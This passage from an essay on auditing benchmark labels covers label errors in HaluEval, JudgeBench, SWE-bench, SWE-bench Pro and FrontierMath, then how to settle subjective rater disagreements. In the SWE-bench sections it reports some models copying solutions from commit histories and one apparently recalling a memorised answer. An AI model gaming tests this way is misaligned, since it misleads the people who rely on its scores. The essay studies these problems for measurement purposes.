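A person decided every item, but the reviewer's verdict got a second human opinion only when Claude disagreed with it. If the reviewer and Claude made the same mistake, nobody corrected it. Reviewing only the disagreements between AI and human raters has the same weakness. It matters most on RewardBench, where Claude and the reviewer had a kappa of only 0.29 and the author decided 21 of the 50 items, compared with 15 of 91 on JudgeBench.

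| Outcome | JudgeBench | RewardBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One model matched the label** | 69 items | 29 items | 10 items |
| Reviewers sided with GPT-6 | 57 | 17 | 8 |
| Reviewers sided with JEV | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Undecided | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| **Neither model matched the label** | 15 items | 14 items | 26 items |
| Reviewers sided with the label | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewers sided with the models | 1 | 5 | 24 |
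| Undecided | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Controls on which reviewers confirmed the label** | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |

A few mistaken verdicts would not overturn GPT-6's 57 to 1 win over JEV on JudgeBench. The result is easiest to trust where reviewers can check the answer by working it out. GPT-6 won the reasoning disputes 27 to 0, the coding disputes 9 to 0 and the mathematics disputes 7 to 0. It won the disputes over expert knowledge 14 to 1, but the reviewers left another 7 undecided.

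When both models rejected a label, it was almost always wrong on HaluEval but rarely clearly wrong on JudgeBench. Someone who had audited only HaluEval might therefore have decided to replace every label that both models rejected. On JudgeBench, this would have replaced 15 labels, only one of which the reviewers judged clearly wrong.

The same verdicts can also be used to compare GPT-6 with the labels. On HaluEval, GPT-6 contradicted 32 labels and the reviewers agreed with it on 28, making GPT-6 about 10 points more accurate than the labels. On JudgeBench, it contradicted 24 labels. The reviewers agreed with GPT-6 on 2 and with the label on 5, and left 17 undecided.

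The HaluEval result is a strong example of a model being more accurate than a benchmark's labels, but not of a model reading better than a person. Each question in that part of HaluEval comes with one answer meant to be correct and one meant to be hallucinated, and the answers are labeled accordingly. Of the 24 labels that the reviewers reversed after both models had rejected them, 23 were on answers that had been labeled hallucinated because they were meant to be wrong, even though the evidence supported them.

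The 20 controls are too few to estimate reliably how often the labels share an error with both models. JEV and GPT-6 both matched the label on 827 of the 990 items. The reviewers checked 20 of these and found no clearly wrong label, though they left two undecided. If 14% of the 827 labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

Disagreement between the labels and a wider group of models is another hint about where bad labels are. At least 10 of 13 other AI judges contradicted the label on 311 items across the three benchmarks' larger samples. JEV and GPT-6 each matched the label on only 9.6% of these items, while guessing would have matched about half because each question had two possible answers. The models therefore had some common reason to prefer the other answer. The label may be wrong, or the models may all be making the same mistake, and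 a reviewer is needed to tell which.

### Coding problems that models kept failing

People usually write the automated tests in a coding benchmark to check one change to a program, so the tests can reject correct solutions that the test writers didn't anticipate.

OpenAI had tried to remove such problems when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 made it into the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw that any of them reported.

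They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

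By these reviewers' standards, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. That counts only the 82 they identified, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The audit also can't show that problems which models fail are more likely to be flawed than problems they pass. To show that, the same engineers would have had to examine some of each, ideally without knowing which were which.

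With six reviewers instead of three, someone is also more likely to object to a sound problem. If each reviewer independently had a 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection, 47% of sound problems would attract at least one. The result therefore depends heavily on the team that checked the objections. That team had no reason to look at unflagged problems, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find flaws that all six reviewers had missed.

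More importantly, the engineers judged the problems, not o3's solutions. A flawed test can reject wrong solutions as well as correct ones. OpenAI says that on the problem with three bugs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. For most of the 82 problems, it doesn't report how many rejected solutions were correct. The 59.4% is therefore the rate of faulty problems among those o3 often failed, and can't be read as the share of its rejected solutions that were correct.

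A model may also pass a flawed test because it remembers the answer from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added in a particular version of the software, which suggests that it remembered the real change.

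Such cases are hard to find by reviewing failures, since the model passed. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and they found the opposite kind of error from OpenAI's engineers. Auditing failures can therefore raise a model's score and auditing passes can lower it, so someone who audits only failures will tend to conclude that the model is better than its score.

### Searching for flaws in both directions

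After the first audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

This time the selection didn't depend only on failure. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two groups then reviewed those tasks separately:

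| | AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | Software engineers, five per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks whose main flaw was overly lenient tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The last row covers tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass, which inflates scores. The engineers chose this flaw as the main problem more than twice as often as the AI agents' review did. OpenAI interprets the overall difference as a sign that the AI-assisted review was conservative. That may be true, but the engineers could also have been too ready to find fault, and the results don't show which group was right.

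The engineers formed a judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis, which protected them from being led by its arguments, much like the two-stage review described earlier. But they reviewed only tasks that a filter had already flagged, with none of the 445 unflagged tasks mixed in as controls. Without those controls, it is hard to interpret the finding that engineers faulted 87% of the tasks they reviewed.

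Models can still pass some of the tasks judged broken. The top pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, which leaves about 144 failures. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the AI-assisted review judged broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Dropping the broken tasks would therefore remove many of a strong model's passes as well as its failures.

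Some models had also passed without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A reviewer who looked only at the final code might well judge a copied solution correct, and would have to see how the model produced it to detect the copying.

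### Errors in expert mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of them contained errors, such as a question too ambiguous to answer or a wrong answer in the key.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores until people had completed a thorough review. It released a corrected version a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and 338 problems remained in the benchmark.

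The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the first covers only fatal errors and the second covers errors in general. For the second figure, a chronology on the website systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7, an error rate of 38%, which is close to that of the rest.

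Epoch describes this as a review of all four difficulty levels, not only of the problems that models had failed. An audit that started from failures would miss fewer errors on a benchmark like this, though, than it would on TRUE. TRUE has two possible labels, so a model and an annotator who are both wrong always give the same answer. When the answer is a specific large number, two independent mistakes will almost never match. If a model's answer matches the key, the key is therefore probably correct, unless the model made the same error as the problem's author or had seen the answer before.

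A model that rejects a published answer can also supply a proof. The reviewer can then confirm the mistake without trusting the model, as they can when given an input that breaks a faulty patch.

Some corrections may have fixed an unclear question to which no model had given a good answer, so the 42% still isn't the share of problems on which a model beat the mathematicians. Counting a model's wins would require comparing its original answers with the corrected key, leaving out problems whose wording had changed. OpenAI supports FrontierMath financially and its models compete on it, which is a good reason for someone else to make that comparison.

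## Questions without a single correct answer

A mathematician can check a proof that a benchmark's answer is wrong, but there is no comparable proof that a customer-service reply is disrespectful. If careful readers still disagree about the reply, it isn't clear what a reviewer's verdict adds.

### Four disagreements about one reply

Suppose a customer asks where to find a refund form, and an agent answers, "As I already told you, it's on page 2." A human rater labels the reply respectful and a model labels it disrespectful. They could disagree for four reasons.

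The human rater may have made a mistake. Perhaps they assumed that the agent had told the customer before, but the transcript shows that this was the agent's first message. A reviewer who reads the transcript will find the mistake.

The AI and human raters may have different thresholds. Both ratings are consistent with the agent being irritated, but the human thinks mild irritation doesn't count as disrespect. A reviewer can apply the guidelines' threshold if the guidelines set one. Otherwise, the reviewer sets a convention with their verdict, as the chest-radiograph panels and the olympiad markers did.

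The instruction may be ambiguous. "Is the reply disrespectful?" could refer to what the agent meant or to how the customer would take it. If the human answered one question and the model the other, both may be right. The reviewer can ask whoever wrote the instruction which meaning they intended. If the writer never considered the difference, someone has to choose a meaning, and both raters should answer the clarified question before anyone decides which of them did better.

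A disagreement may also be about values. For example, the human rater may think that blunt speech treats customers as capable adults, while the model's label fits the view that customer service agents owe everyone courtesy. A reviewer who takes a side adds one more opinion. A reviewer with thirty years in customer service could better predict how customers will react, but that experience would not show how much their reactions should matter.

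| Source of the disagreement | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Slip about a fact | Discovers the answer |
| Different threshold | Applies a written cutoff, or sets a convention |
| Ambiguous instruction | Finds out what the writer meant, or sets a convention |
| Taste or values | Adds one more opinion |

The labels alone don't show which of these happened. One test is to have both raters rank several replies from most to least respectful. If they rank the replies the same way but label them differently, they have different thresholds. If the rankings differ, the cause is probably something else.

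Consistency is a poor test of whether an annotator's labels reflect their views. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it, and so keeps labelling "Whatever you say, boss" as inoffensive. Anyone who saw only the labels might think this was the annotator's settled view, so a researcher has to ask for the annotator's reasons.

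### Disagreement as noise and as information

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise that hides the true label. They take a majority vote, have the annotators discuss each item until they agree, or drop the disputed items. Others treat disagreement as information about how people differ, and keep every label. On the most extreme version of this view, no annotator's answer to a subjective question is more valid than anyone else's.

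Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how researchers should treat disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one correct answer, so researchers should resolve any disagreement. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on a person's own experience and beliefs, so researchers should expect disagreement and record it. Image classification is in between, because guidelines can define the categories fairly well but some pictures are ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll add that some disagreement on subjective tasks is still error, since people get tired and misread instructions on those tasks too.

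Forcing raters to agree can also produce misleading labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programs by type of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. They succeeded, but their results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would agree with. The coders may have applied the scheme perfectly, and a second panel trained on the same scheme would probably have confirmed their labels. A model that put the two programs in different categories would have been wrong under the scheme, even though most viewers would have agreed with it.

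Sorting whole tasks by subjectivity is a sensible start, but all four sources of disagreement can occur within one task. If researchers can tell mistakes from differences in values, it would be better to correct only the mistakes, because resolving every disagreement erases real differences of opinion and keeping every label preserves the mistakes.

### Asking annotators to reconsider their reasons

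Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues developed a way to do this in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). They could choose more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence reason for each.

At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 combinations of label and reason, including their own, with names removed. They judged independently whether each reason made sense for its label and didn't have to agree on a single answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

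In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had chosen "entailment", one "contradiction" and two "neutral". On rereading, the annotators who had chosen "entailment" and "contradiction" rejected their own reasons. The two who had chosen "neutral" stood by their reason, that the text gives no maximum price. This left "neutral" as the only label, without anyone having to overrule an annotator.

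| | Labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that an author still accepted | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels whose reasons most colleagues accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 distinct labels, so some of the disagreement came from mistakes, but much of it remained. This count is weak evidence of how common mistakes are elsewhere, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the sentence pairs from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

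Agreement is higher in the last row partly because the rule used there removes labels that most colleagues reject, whether or not the reading behind them is mistaken. The rule can also keep an error, as in the newspaper example, where two of the three colleagues accepted the reason for "contradiction" although its author had withdrawn it.

Self-review, like any consistency check, can miss repeated mistakes. It can also remove a good label, because someone with a defensible minority view may give it up after reading three reasons for another label. Hiding the names should reduce the pressure to conform.

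Even so, the method is useful when a model and a human disagree. Researchers could put the model's label and reason into the anonymous pool. If the human then withdraws their label, that is good evidence that it was a mistake, and no reviewer has had to decide whose values are better. The withdrawal doesn't show that the model's label was right.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which labels annotators would withdraw. They gave GPT-4 the labels and the annotators' reasons and had it score how well each reason fitted its label. The annotators had withdrawn 46 of the 100 labels GPT-4 scored lowest, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Ranking the labels by how many approvals their reasons got from fellow annotators put 47 withdrawn labels in the bottom 100. Over the whole list, GPT-4's ranking was clearly worse at identifying withdrawn labels than the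 ranking by approvals.

Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to see whether the remaining disagreement looked like error around one shared truth or like stable differences between people. When an error was defined as a label that departed from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous sentence pairs. When it was defined as a label the person later rejected, the odds were somewhat lower for ambiguous pairs. People apparently stood by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others read them differently. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than one shared truth.

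Chew and colleagues' evidence for individual truths is mixed. They modelled who accepted whose labels. By their own criterion, individual truths should make acceptance vary much more between particular pairs of labeller and judge than between items, but the variance was 0.23 between pairs and 0.94 between items. The variance between judges was 1.16, which mainly shows that some were stricter, and they may just have had a higher threshold for accepting labels. The pairs also include annotators judging their own labels, which they may have favored. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators could agree with each other more than with the rest because of shared habits, training or expertise, so this pattern doesn't prove that there are several truths.

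### Three human answers to compare with one model

Researchers who keep several labels per item still need a rule for combining them before comparing people with a model, and the choice of rule can change the result. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' answers break professional codes of ethics, such as those for Russian notaries and doctors. Half of the requests are "benign", designed so that a model can answer without breaking the code. A language model judges whether each answer violates a particular clause.

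Three specialists labelled 660 answers to benign requests without seeing the judge's verdicts, and an adjudicator decided the cases they left unsettled. The judge found violations in 81 of the answers (12.3%).

| How the human labels are combined | Human violation rate | Gap from the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator's label where the specialists left a case unsettled | 13.6% | 1.4 points |
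| Majority vote, with the adjudicator breaking ties | 18.9% | 6.7 points |
| Every individual label counted | 21.2% | 9.0 points |

With the adjudicator's labels, people found nine more violations than the model, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.243). With the majority vote, they found 44 more. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.01 for that gap however much the two sets of flagged answers overlap, although it overstates the significance here because many of the answers are to the same requests. Someone could therefore use the same specialists and the same answers to report either that the model judge flags violations about as often as people do or that it misses many of the violations people see.

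The adjudicator must have cleared at least 35 answers that the majority rule counts as violations. We can't tell from the rates whether the adjudicator was correcting specialists who had misread those answers or clauses, or just required a clearer conflict before calling something a violation. In the second case, the lower rate reflects one person's threshold. Anichkov and colleagues did decide to use the adjudicated label before collecting any, so they didn't choose it because it favored their judge.

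Although people and the model flagged answers at similar rates, the published p-value implies that they disagreed on about 47 of the 660, with 28 flagged only by people and 19 only by the model. Both saw notes on how each request was meant to threaten the clause, which may have led them to the same conclusions.

### Estimating what a group thinks

Some questions about opinions have a correct answer, such as what share of women would find a comment toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare models with people on this kind of question in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They count an answer as right if it is close to the average judgment of a named group, when its members give their own opinions.

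The study used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the relevant group. Without seeing any ratings, the models estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

That standard is easier to meet than it seems. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. If one woman's answer is used to estimate that percentage, her "yes" counts as 100% and her "no" as 0%, so the estimate is off by 40 or 60 points. The average of four women's answers is typically off by about 24 points, and a model only has to match that. If the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100 across comments, always answering "50%" would do as well as averaging two women's answers.

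The woman who disagrees with the model hasn't made a mistake either, because she was asked for her own opinion and gave it. Her answer is a poor estimate of the group's view only because one person is a very small sample.

A fairer comparison is with people who also had to estimate the group's percentage. The GPT models that Amin and colleagues tested also beat these people on average, including those who belonged to the group. Other models did worse than the GPT models, and some did worse than the human estimators. Models were also less accurate for narrower and rarer groups. People outperformed most of the models at predicting how the views of men and non-binary people would differ on each comment.

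Predicting opinions well doesn't give a model the authority to speak for the people who hold them. Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions call for the affected people to take part, even if a model could estimate their average view more accurately. An average also hides how opinion is divided. An average of 50% could mean that everyone finds a comment borderline, or that half the group is certain it is toxic and the other half is certain it isn't.

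### What people would say after reflection

Another proposal is that the better label is the one people would give if they had more information and time to think. Philosophers call views held under such conditions considered judgments. This standard works well for oversights, since a rater who reads the transcript changes the label. It is less clear that it can settle a difference in values.

Which rater is right depends on whose considered judgment is the standard. Customers and customer-service agents might both think carefully about the refund reply and reach different conclusions. The best way to choose the group is by the purpose of the label. A company that wants to know how its replies affect customers should ask customers, and should say so before the review starts. That makes the standard usable, but choosing a different group could still make the other rater right.

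Informed people may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three certified psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to rate chatbot responses about mental health. Their disagreements were systematic rather than random, and were greatest for responses on suicide and self-harm, where a reliable answer matters most. A defender of considered judgment can reply that reflection may still rule out some labels, even if more than one remains. In the newspaper example, it ruled out two of three. When two or more labels remain, researchers can report how many informed people support each. A model can predict that split correctly, but the split doesn't make either rater's label wrong.

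Discussion may also produce agreement without improving judgment. If three people in a panel of five call the reply disrespectful, the other two may give in because they are outnumbered. Researchers can test for this by running many panels, some starting with a majority for "respectful" and some with a majority for "disrespectful", and collecting final verdicts privately. If each panel ends with the verdict its majority started with, conformity is the likely explanation. If most panels reach the same verdict regardless of their starting majority, a fact or an argument probably changed people's minds. That argument could still be bad but persuasive, like some of the model explanations discussed earlier.

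Even sincere reflection can change the question people are answering. When Amin and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes, several models estimated group opinion less accurately. While reasoning, the models tended to shift from estimating how many people would find a comment toxic to applying a definition of toxicity. After ten minutes of discussion, a panel might similarly decide that "As I already told you" merely states a fact, although it would annoy most customers. If the company wants to know how customers will feel, customers' first reactions are better evidence than the panel's considered view.

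### Three claims a review can support

When a question has no single correct answer, reviewers can still show that a label follows a stated rule, predicts a named group's view, or is one the group supports after reflection. Suppose the agent really had told the customer where the form was, and researchers check the reply against all three standards.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Invented result for the refund reply |
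|---|---|---|
| The label follows the rule | A written rule, and reviewers who cite the part they applied | The rule bans only insults and threats, so the reply is respectful |
| The label predicts customers' views | Ratings from a random sample of customers | 70% find it disrespectful |
| Customers endorse the label after reflection | Private verdicts after customers read the transcript and arguments for both labels | 48% find it disrespectful |

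The model called the reply disrespectful, which is wrong under the company's rule but matches most customers' first reaction. After reflection, customers are almost evenly divided, so neither label has clear support. A researcher who chose the standard after seeing these results could declare either rater correct. Researchers therefore have to choose the standard before the review, and any report that the model was right has to name it.
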